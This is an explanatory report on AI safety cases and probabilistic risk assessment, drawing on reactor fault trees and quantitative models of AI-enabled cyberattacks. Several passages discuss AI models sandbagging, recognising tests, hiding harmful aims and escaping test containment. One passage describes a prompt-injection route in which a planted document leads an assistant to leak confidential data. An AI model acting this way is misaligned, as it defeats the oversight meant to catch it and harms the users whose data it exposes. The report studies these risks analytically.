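In an alignment assessment, testers put a model in situations where it could lie, break rules or evade oversight, and record what it does. Clymer and colleagues divide the resulting argument into two claims. The first is that the model has a safety property, such as following its developer's rules, wherever testers can judge its behaviour reliably. The second is that it will keep that property once people are using it.

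Rare inputs threaten the second claim, because users will submit far more of them than any tester can. Engineers in other fields use redundancy to handle rare failures. For example, a car has an independent brake for each wheel. If a model and two others checking its work each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a billion cases. If one jailbreak defeats all three, they could fail together once in 1,000 cases. Clymer and colleagues' argument therefore depends mostly on showing that such shared failures are unlikely, by listing their possible causes and ruling them out one by one. They concede that the list may be incomplete.

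Conditions can also change between testing and use. A model trained on its evaluators' approval may be honest while they can check its answers and stop being honest when the work becomes too hard for them to check. Another may behave well for an hour but drift over a month. Releasing a system in stages lets developers notice gradual changes, but they may get no warning if a model behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

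Testers can also lose control of the test conditions. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials, to get in. A developer that cites a contained test as evidence therefore needs evidence that the containment worked.

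*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from ordinary work can sandbag (deliberately underperform) only on capability tests, or behave well in an alignment assessment and differently elsewhere. Test results can mislead even if the model has no harmful aims. If it is more careful when a scenario looks artificial, the results show only how it behaves in scenarios of that kind.

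Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has harmful aims and would hide them. The model then behaves well throughout a set of tests, as a harmless model certainly would. If $r$ is the probability that a harmful model would also have behaved well throughout, the chance that this model is harmful becomes

$$\frac{0.05\,r}{0.05\,r + 0.95}$$

The clean result reduces the chance from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent if $r$ is 0.1, but only to about 4.5 percent if $r$ is 0.9. Running more tests of the same kind won't help much if a model that recognises one of them would recognise them all, so the developer needs separate evidence about $r$.

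Tests of whether a model is capable of deception can help support a claim that it is safe. Anthropic tests Mythos Preview's *covert capabilities*, including its ability to keep secrets and to reason without revealing the reasoning. Anthropic does not believe the model can deceive well enough to invalidate the rest of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar argument, that a system cannot be faking good behaviour because it lacks the abilities to do so.

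The alignment assessment relies on a narrower inability argument. The developer claims that the model couldn't hide an intention to do serious damage, but no longer claims that it couldn't do the damage. This argument has the same weaknesses as other inability arguments, including imperfect elicitation, possible sandbagging and the likelihood that it will stop holding as models become more capable. If it fails, the alignment assessment loses much of its value.

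### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research could in principle avoid this dependence on behaviour. If researchers could read a model's reasoning from its internal activity, they could check whether it recognised a test or meant to deceive them. Clymer and colleagues describe an ambitious version of this argument, in which researchers determine what the model believes, find that it believes its actions are harmless, and show that it is well enough informed for that belief to be reliable.

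According to one 2024 assessment, nobody had definitively located a language model's beliefs, or shown that it has beliefs of its own as well as a model of what people on the internet believe. A signal that matches known cases of deception may also miss an unfamiliar kind. In 2026, Anthropic described its interpretability work on recent models as limited and treated it as additional reassurance rather than the main support for its conclusion.

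Auditors can test their own methods by training models with known behaviour and checking whether they can predict what those models will do. Anthropic has tried to create misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. However, it studied Claude Sonnet 4 models, and says the finding is significantly limited in how far it applies to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

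Clymer and colleagues' fourth family of arguments, deference, would leave these judgements to AI advisers. Developers could check an adviser's competence by testing it on questions whose answers people already know. They would still need a trustworthiness argument that it reports its judgements honestly, particularly on questions too hard for people to check. Consulting several advisers protects against individual errors, but not against flaws they share because they were trained similarly.

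### What a clean record is worth

The deployment record comes from real users and real targets, so no one has to guess how well a test represents them. But it covers only the past, and attackers' habits can change quickly. On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 24 November, Martin reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. A safety case that relied on the lack of an observed rise in attacks as of September would have needed revision within about two months.

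The NCSC added that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The speed, scale and persistence of the attacks had increased, but under the cyber template that increase would not count as uplift. The figures also cover attacks made with many models, so they do not show how much any one developer's system contributed.

A clean record has a further weakness as evidence about harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide that it cannot risk getting caught, and do nothing noticeable for many months after its public release. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were so poor at concealment that they would have given some sign earlier. It treats the good record of those models as some evidence about Mythos Preview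 too, but gives past record less weight than it did when assessing previous models, because capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between earlier releases.

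## How does probabilistic risk assessment arrive at a number?

A probabilistic risk assessment begins as a list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick write the answers to their three questions as a set of triplets,

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \qquad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ is the damage it causes. Each scenario is really a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, for example. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count some accidents twice.

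Finding $p_i$ is the hard part, because severe accidents are too rare for analysts to count them and divide by the years of operation. Analysts instead break each scenario into smaller events that happen often enough to provide data, such as a pump failing to start, and calculate the probability of the combination.

### Event trees and fault trees

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes the usual order of work. Analysts first define the outcomes they want to avoid, then look for *initiating events*, which are disturbances that could lead to those outcomes if nothing stopped them. For each initiating event, they draw an *event tree* that branches at every safeguard according to whether it works.

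Take a reactor that needs electricity to cool its core and loses its grid connection once every ten years on average. It has two diesel generators, A and B, either of which can power the cooling alone. (The figures in this example are invented, and a real reactor has more safeguards.) If A starts, the core is safe. If A fails, the event tree branches again, and the core is still safe if B starts. Only the path on which both fail ends in core damage. The frequency of that path is the frequency of grid failures, times the probability that A fails, times the probability that B fails given that A has failed.

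To find the probability that a safeguard fails, the analyst draws a *fault tree*, working backwards from the failure to its possible causes. Logic gates connect the causes. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it do, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose a generator fails if its engine is faulty ($E$) or its starter battery is flat ($S$). The event at the top of the tree, no power from either generator, is then

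$$T = (E_A \lor S_A) \land (E_B \lor S_B)$$

Multiplying this out gives four pairs: two faulty engines, two flat batteries, and the two ways of combining one faulty engine with one flat battery. Each pair is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the top event, so the plant still has power if only one of the two occurs.

Cut sets are useful even before anyone has figures. If both generators drew fuel from one tank, an empty tank would be a minimal cut set with a single member, and an engineer could see that the second generator was no protection against it. Real assessments are too big to check by eye, so software finds the cut sets. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, calls these assessments "veritable forests" of trees, and Apostolakis mentions thousands of scenarios involving multiple failures.

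Now suppose that when the grid fails, each engine has a 0.0007 chance of being faulty and each battery a 0.0003 chance of being flat. At an OR gate the analyst can add small probabilities like these, because the chance of both happening is negligible, so each generator fails with probability 0.001. At an AND gate the analyst multiplies, provided that the failures are independent. Both generators then fail with probability one in a million, and the frequency of core damage is

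$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-7} \text{ per year}$$

or once in ten million years.

### Failures with a shared cause

That figure depends heavily on the engines failing independently. The same mechanic may have serviced both engines and made the same mistake on each, or a flood may reach both. When two or more components fail within a short time because of a single shared cause, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Analysts can include the shared causes they know about, such as the fuel tank, in the fault tree, but they need another way to allow for the rest.

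The simplest is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from a cause that disables the whole group. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's own analysts, divides a component's total failure probability $Q_t$ into an independent part and a shared part:

$$Q_t = (1-\beta)\,Q_t + \beta\,Q_t$$

Two generators can therefore fail together by coincidence or from a shared cause. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, so that $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that both fail is

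$$\big((1-\beta)Q_t\big)^2 + \beta Q_t = 0.0009^2 + 0.0001 \approx 10^{-4}$$

The frequency of core damage rises about a hundredfold, from once in ten million years to about once in 100,000 years, even though each generator is as reliable as before. The chance of both generators failing at the same time by coincidence, which produced the original figure, now accounts for less than 1 percent of the total.

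The beta-factor model is too pessimistic about adding a third generator. It assumes that a shared cause would disable all three, so the third would make no noticeable difference. The NRC handbook explains that the model ignores cases in which only some of the group fail, and that most plants now use models that estimate those cases separately. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives average figures from American plants. When a component fails, the chance that a shared cause has disabled its whole group is about 0.02 for a pair and about 0.005 for a group of three. With those figures, a third generator would cut the frequency of core damage by a factor of about four, compared with a factor of a thousand if failures were independent.

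The shared fraction varies widely around these averages. For the travelling screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, Ma and Kvarfordt put the shared fraction for a pair at 0.15 when the cause is extreme environmental conditions. A mass of seagrass, for example, is likely to reach both screens at once.

### Where the inputs come from

Most of the figures for ordinary equipment come from failure records. In *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, Idaho National Laboratory turns the records of American plants into probability distributions, which the NRC uses in its models of individual reactors. A plant also has its own history, usually too short to rely on alone. Kaplan and Garrick combine the two with Bayes' theorem, which revises an initial estimate in the light of new evidence:

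$$p(\phi \mid E) = \frac{p(\phi)\,p(E \mid \phi)}{p(E)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the unknown failure frequency and $E$ is the plant's own experience. Suppose the industry's records are given the weight of one failure in 1,000 attempts to start a generator, and this plant has had two failures in 500 attempts. The plant's record alone gives a failure probability of 0.004, but combining it with the industry's gives three in 1,500, or 0.002. Someone still has to decide which other plants are similar enough to include in the industry's records.

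Common-cause failures are much harder to estimate because so few occur. American plants had about 33 a year in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The decline is good for safety, but the researchers name it as one of the biggest problems for future estimates. Analysts have made up for the scarce data by pooling different kinds of equipment, which introduces its own errors. When the researchers separated the types, their starting estimates for strainers were two to three times the pooled figure, while those for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 percent below it.

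When records are insufficient, analysts rely on tests and expert judgement. For example, the NRC handbook covers sites where equipment at one reactor can back up another. Nobody has yet calculated how often a shared cause disables equipment at both reactors. A preliminary review found that about a tenth of 341 recorded common-cause events involved similar components at more than one reactor. Analysts following the handbook therefore multiply the single-reactor figures by 0.1 for now and check how much their results depend on that choice.

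### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Even someone who knew a generator's exact failure rate, say one in 1,000 attempts, could not predict whether it would start tonight. Analysts call this randomness *aleatory* uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 300 is *epistemic*. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more testing would reduce it. The distinction corresponds to Kaplan and Garrick's between frequency and probability.

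Analysts usually use *Monte Carlo simulation* to carry the second kind of uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. If the two generators are the same model, the computer should use the same value for both in each round, because any error in the estimate applies to both.

Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that the generators' failure probability and $\beta$ are each within a factor of three of the figures above, and that the frequency of grid failures is within a factor of two. If the uncertainties are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the results lie between one core damage accident in about 550,000 years and one in about 18,000. The median is still close to one in 100,000 years, but the mean is higher, about one in 60,000, because the highest frequencies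 raise it.

This range covers only the uncertainties the analyst included. If the analyst had forgotten common causes and treated the failures as independent, 95 percent of the simulated results would have been below one accident in a million years. The median with common causes included is ten times that rate. A narrow range may therefore just mean that the analyst left something out.

Kaplan and Garrick propose a way to allow for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They add a row labelled "other" to the table and estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, using as evidence the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. If one had, it would have its own row. This makes the gap visible, but the evidence is weak for events so rare that none would be expected in the period observed, so the result depends mostly on the initial estimate. The row also needs a figure for damage, and years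 without an accident provide no evidence of how bad an unforeseen one would be.

### Comparing the result with a target

For a reactor, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the sequences, from every initiating event, that end in core damage. The NRC calls the total the *core damage frequency* and treats it as the first measure of risk. Later stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm. The usual American benchmark for core damage is one accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. In the example, losing the grid would account for about a tenth of that benchmark, leaving the rest for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and all other causes.

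Whether a plant meets its target can depend on which figure the analyst compares with the target. If the limit for this one initiating event were one accident in 50,000 years, the median and the mean would both meet it, but the upper end of the 90 percent range would be nearly three times the limit. The rule therefore has to specify both the limit and the level of confidence required.

### Which safeguard matters most?

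*Importance measures* show how the result depends on each part of the system. One common measure is how far the risk would fall if a particular failure never happened, and another is how far it would rise if the failure were certain. With $\beta = 0.1$, the example gives these results:

| Change to the plant | Core damage frequency per year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | |
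| Generator A never fails independently | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | Falls by less than 1 percent |
| No shared causes of failure | $8.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | Falls by 99 percent |
| Generator A out of service | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | Rises about tenfold |

A better engine for A would barely help if the shared causes remained. Having different mechanics service the two generators might help a lot, and so might keeping A out of service for less time. Lochbaum reports that the nuclear industry uses results like these to decide which components to inspect and test most.

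### Is the ranking worth more than the number?

Apostolakis argues that the main purpose of probabilistic risk assessment is to learn how a system can fail and which failures deserve attention first, "not to produce a set of numbers". Apostolakis also says that experienced analysts look first at the uncertainties and the dominant scenarios, and that they become more suspicious the lower the reported probabilities are.

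The best support for this view comes from an early study of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers using a traditional qualitative method had identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. The quantitative study found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were not on the list. In another case, analysts studied a chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah, while it was under construction. They found that the largest risk to workers was that vapour would build up and ignite in an airlock leading to a furnace. The builders added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

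But people outside the profession tend to take the headline number literally. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative analysis, and so from producing the rankings, until after the Challenger accident in 1986. A reassuring total can also mislead, because it doesn't show what the assessment left out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (2000) that reactor assessments considered only damage to the core and omitted the spent fuel stored in pools, which made their results "overly optimistic".

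Apostolakis answers that responsible organisations never decide on the number alone. They keep their traditional safety requirements, such as spare equipment and generous margins, and have independent experts review each assessment. Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, objects that this defence depends on telling good assessments from bad ones, which is itself a black art. Apostolakis also concedes that the method handles some causes of accidents poorly or not at all: operators who make an emergency worse, faulty software, design errors, and a bad safety culture. For software, Apostolakis approves of analysts' refusal to use failure rates based on dubious assumptions, and would rely on extensive testing and on using several different programs.

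Some errors in the numbers leave the ranking unchanged. If the grid failed twice as often as the analyst thought, every frequency in the table would double and the order would stay the same. An error in $\beta$, however, changes the ranking. An analyst who assumed the engines failed independently would attribute the whole risk to coincidental failures and recommend better engines, without checking whether the same people serviced them.

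How much the absolute number matters also depends on the decision. Apostolakis observes that industries first use these assessments to find and fix weaknesses, and only later to relax requirements that seem to add little safety. An engineer who vents an airlock needs to know only that the airlock contributes a large part of the risk. Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard, or to show that a system falls below a risk threshold, needs the total risk estimate to be about right.

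## What has probabilistic risk assessment produced for AI?

Two projects in 2025 tried to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI. One is a workbook for examining an AI system across a very wide range of hazards. The other is a set of nine detailed models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Neither produces an overall risk figure like a reactor's core damage frequency.

### A wide search for hazards

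An AI assessor has to identify the harmful outcomes as well as the routes to them, whereas a reactor analyst knows from the start which outcome to avoid. Wisakanto and colleagues organise the search around four kinds of *aspect*: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its *affordances* (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of the world it could damage. The assessor imagines each aspect in turn at the highest level it could plausibly reach while everything else stays fixed. For knowledge of cybersecurity, for example, the assessor asks what new harm would become possible if the system knew as much as it plausibly could. The assessor also considers harm that the system could cause by doing something well or by doing something badly.

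The next step is to trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm, working forwards from the system or backwards from the damage. In one example, an AI assistant answers questions by looking up stored documents. Someone plants a document with hidden instructions, and an ordinary query later retrieves it. The assistant follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider.

The assessor estimates the likelihood of each step in a pathway. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of planting the document, the assistant obeys hidden instructions 30 percent of the time, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody stops the transfer. The whole pathway then has a probability of 3 in 10,000. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27, so there is good reason to ask only for a range. The workbook has nine likelihood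 levels, from above 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion, and six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The resulting *report card* shows the highest risk level in each part of the taxonomy and the highest overall. Using the maximum prevents mild scenarios from averaging out a serious one, but it hides how risk adds up across scenarios. A system with 50 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a given harm, has about a 5 percent chance of causing it at least once. Its report card would look the same as that of a system with only one such scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference. Reactor analysts add the frequencies together, which is necessary for comparing a system with a limit on total risk.

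Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth rather than depth because they preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their 2025 workbook was a spreadsheet in early user testing, and expert reviewers wanted assessors to do calibration exercises before starting.

### Nine cyberattacks in detail

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, sets out a six-step method. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

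The first step was to combine types of attacker, target and method. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study models nine, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals secrets. One of the nine is ransomware against small businesses. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

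The second step was to express each scenario as a product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues divided the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They assumed that the attacker must succeed at every stage, so that

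$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where $s_i$ is success at stage $i$ and $B$ is the AI's score on a relevant benchmark, or the baseline if there is no AI.

Next came the baseline, which describes a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. For small-business ransomware it has ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4 percent chance of success, and a loss of about \$0.8 million each time:

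$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{m} \approx \$102\text{m per year}$$

The fourth step was to choose measures of AI ability that could stand in for its usefulness to attackers. The cyber study uses the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five from each.

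They then asked experts to connect the tasks with the attack. A typical question was how likely a gang would be to complete a certain stage of the attack if a given task were the hardest its AI could solve. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. This procedure is called a modified Delphi study. One scenario took 50 estimates per expert, so nine human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and used its answers instead. One human expert checked these answers for implausible values.

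Finally, the researchers put the estimates into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it, and sampled from it repeatedly. In each round, the computer picked one expert and drew every value from that expert's ranges, so if an expert was pessimistic about several stages, those pessimistic estimates were used together.

### How much did AI add to the expected harm?

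In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected annual loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Invoice fraud by amateurs had the largest relative increase, because the simulated experts judged that AI already helped people research victims and write personalised emails. This proportion of scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

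Expected losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall also came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For unbounded quantities, the study calculates the mean as

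$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the limits and $m$ is the most likely value. A baseline range of 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 23.5 (invented figures). An expert who keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15 reduces the mean to 10, without believing that AI makes attackers any worse.

The results for small-business ransomware show how wide the uncertainty is. These ranges contain 90 percent of the values sampled from the simulated experts:

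| Quantity | With late-2025 AI | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% to 15% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | \$0.28m to \$1.8m | \$0.38m to \$1.5m |
| Total loss per year | \$8.8m to \$1.75bn | \$30m to \$2.9bn |

With late-2025 AI, the top of the range for total loss is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, from about \$103 million to about \$196 million, but that increase is small compared with the range around either figure.

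Even this range covers only uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much a very bad year might cost. Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that they probably underestimate risk where rare, extremely damaging attacks account for much of the harm. Two other simplifications raise the estimates, because the models assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't improve.

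### Human and simulated experts

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the nine human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70 percent lower, the total would be less than 3 percent of the human figure. In the study itself, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

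Unlike the simulated experts, the human experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is reasonable when nobody has seen such a system in use. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones.

The study may understate the risk in all eight scenarios that depend entirely on simulated estimates, though the human experts were not necessarily right. The narrower simulated ranges are also weak evidence of agreement, because the five simulated experts were all the same model.

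### How good are the inputs?

The baseline depends on records of past attacks, which are incomplete because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Sources disagreed widely about how many ransomware victims pay. In one survey, 56 percent had paid and recovered their data, while two other sources suggested that about 30 percent paid. Murray and colleagues used 30 percent. To estimate the average ransom, they multiplied a figure of \$106,000 by the ratio of mean to median in older data, which gave about \$550,000. As a check, they calculated that the whole ransomware industry would earn about \$600 million a year if everyone in it did as well as these gangs, compared with a published estimate of \$813 million for 2024. The two figures are fairly close, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the losses in the baseline.

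Analysts will also find it hard to update a no-AI baseline. The study drew mostly on records from before attackers widely adopted AI, but newer records increasingly include attacks that used it.

The connection between benchmark scores and harm is even weaker. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data links a benchmark score to any of the quantities in their models. They found no suitable benchmark for manipulating people, and they used Cybench to estimate the success of ransom demands because it includes cryptography tasks. They concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

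Expert judgement fills these gaps, with mixed results. The researchers approached 43 specialists and recruited nine. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts who disagree with the group ought to be less certain and so give wider ranges, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. A small test of a reviewer had a more encouraging result. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was checking, and the expert objected to all three.

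The estimates also go out of date quickly. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark and OpenAI's o3 on the other to represent "late-2025 AI". A year later, OpenAI's Astra models could break into the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network without help. The study's scale ends at the hardest task it samples from each benchmark, so it gives the same estimate for an AI that can barely solve that task and a far more capable one.

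### Turning the estimates into thresholds

AI developers have mostly defined their cyber thresholds by what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) objects that a capability alone does not show how much harm would follow. It proposes using Bayesian networks to combine benchmark results, red-teaming and evidence about actual attacks, and to revise the estimates as new evidence arrives. Its case study breaks AI-assisted phishing into measurable parts, such as how convincing and personalised the messages are, how many an attacker can send, and how well countermeasures work.

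The SaferAI network is more limited. Analysts can use it to calculate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but not to infer the chance of success at one stage from success at another. Jackson and colleagues describe how to build a more flexible model and how to reason towards a threshold, but they do not propose a particular one.

### Has anyone checked the forecasts against events?

Engineers can check a flood model against flood records. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, AI risk models have no such check, and even cybersecurity data is too poor to provide one easily. Waiting for enough disasters to test the models would defeat their purpose.

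*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) predicts that more automated AI systems will be more likely to cause harm, but leaves testing this to future work. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a threefold difference, researchers would need data on more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. They would also need to know how many systems of each kind were in use, so that they could convert incident counts into rates.

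Insurers have the same difficulty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes incident data as scarce but growing quickly, and warns that AI will change so fast that tables of past losses will become outdated. One substitute is to simulate deployments and record how they fail, but someone would have to validate the simulation.

Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of an attack. This would test individual steps in the model without waiting for a disaster. They also expect some predicted effects to be observable in the real world. For example, one of their models forecasts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to detect that increase. Attributing it to a particular level of AI ability would still be hard, because AI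 and attackers' habits are changing at the same time.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which fits the general direction of these forecasts. The rise does not test the size of the predicted losses, because the models cover specific kinds of attack, and a general rise does not show how much money victims lost or which scenarios caused the losses.

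### Why completeness is harder for AI than for a reactor

Reactor analysts can miss scenarios too, but they study one plant with a fixed purpose and known machinery. A general-purpose AI system has no single equivalent of core damage, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy is exhaustive at its most detailed levels, and expect assessors to add hazards to it.

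An AI system can also cause harm by working properly. In a reactor's event tree, the branch where a backup generator starts is the safe one. But if an AI model writes a persuasive message for a fraudster, no component has failed, so an analyst who looks only for malfunctions will miss the harm.

The usual way to allow for missing routes in a Bayesian network is a *leak term*, the probability that the harm occurs through some cause outside the model. If $\lambda$ is the leak and each listed route $j$ has an independent probability $p_j$, the probability of harm is

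$$P = 1 - (1-\lambda)\prod_j (1-p_j)$$

To illustrate with invented figures, three listed routes with a 2 percent chance each give a total of about 5.9 percent. Adding a 5 percent leak, the chance of harm through an unlisted route, raises the total to about 10.6 percent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged that they had not included every route. Any other value would have been a guess about routes they had not thought of. They also found that experts could give credible estimates only for narrowly defined scenarios, so the nine models together do not give a figure for total cyber risk.

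Attacks without precedent are particularly hard to include, because multiplying a historical baseline of zero by the effect of AI still gives zero. For example, if no amateur currently attacks uranium plants, the estimated risk from amateurs stays at zero however much AI helps them. The cyber study also excludes combinations that seem unrealistic for the attacker's skill, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. But AI can change what is realistic. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month.

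Unlike faulty pumps, attackers also adapt to what analysts and defenders do. A criminal who finds one route blocked will try another, so defending the listed routes can make the unlisted ones more common and their past frequencies a poor guide. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. An analyst who treated the two methods as independent would miss the connection between them.

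Unlike a turbine, an AI model may deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when it recognises a test. Sandbagging and poor elicitation would both lower the benchmark scores used throughout the SaferAI models, so every scenario would understate the risk. Murray and colleagues call this a massive common cause of underestimation, and think its probability would outweigh every other parameter if they included it. Adding more scenarios would not help, because they would depend on the same scores.

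When an accident reveals a sequence that reactor analysts missed, they can add it to the assessments of similar plants that will run for decades. AI models are replaced much sooner, and the lessons of an incident involving one model may not apply to the next.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates are subjective and that other assessors might not reproduce them. They argue that an order-of-magnitude estimate with written reasoning is still a better basis for a decision than calling a catastrophe "plausible" or relying on unexamined intuition. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay level, its makers know to look for a mistake.

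The comparison between human and simulated experts supports this reply. Because both groups gave numbers for each part of the attack, the researchers could trace the gap between their totals to particular quantities. If both groups had only called the risk "high", nobody would have seen the disagreement or had a reason to collect better data on the number of attackers.

The reply is weaker when someone has to decide whether to release a system. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for a global catastrophe, a probability far below 1 percent can still imply enormous expected harm, so decision-makers need a reasoned case that the danger is real more than they need a precise figure. That may justify caution, but it doesn't help distinguish a system that is safe enough from one that isn't, because assessors could probably make such a case about any sufficiently capable system. Murray and colleagues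 recommend using their figures for comparisons, such as which defences to improve first, but advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. For example, a limit of \$500 million a year on ransomware losses would fall well inside their ranges for both levels of AI, so a decision-maker could not tell from those ranges whether losses would stay under the limit.

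## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

The cyberattack models rely on expert judgement because too few AI-enabled attacks have been recorded to use counts instead. For other kinds of failure, a developer can run the system many times and count the failures. A count of zero is hard to interpret, because a system that has never failed in testing may still fail at a rate too low for the tests to reveal.

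### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system has an unknown probability $p$ of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run, the tester can ask how large $p$ could be before such a run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 percent or less, the limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

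because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 in 100. A claim of one in a million needs about three million clean trials. If one failure occurs along the way, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim needs about 4.7 million trials.

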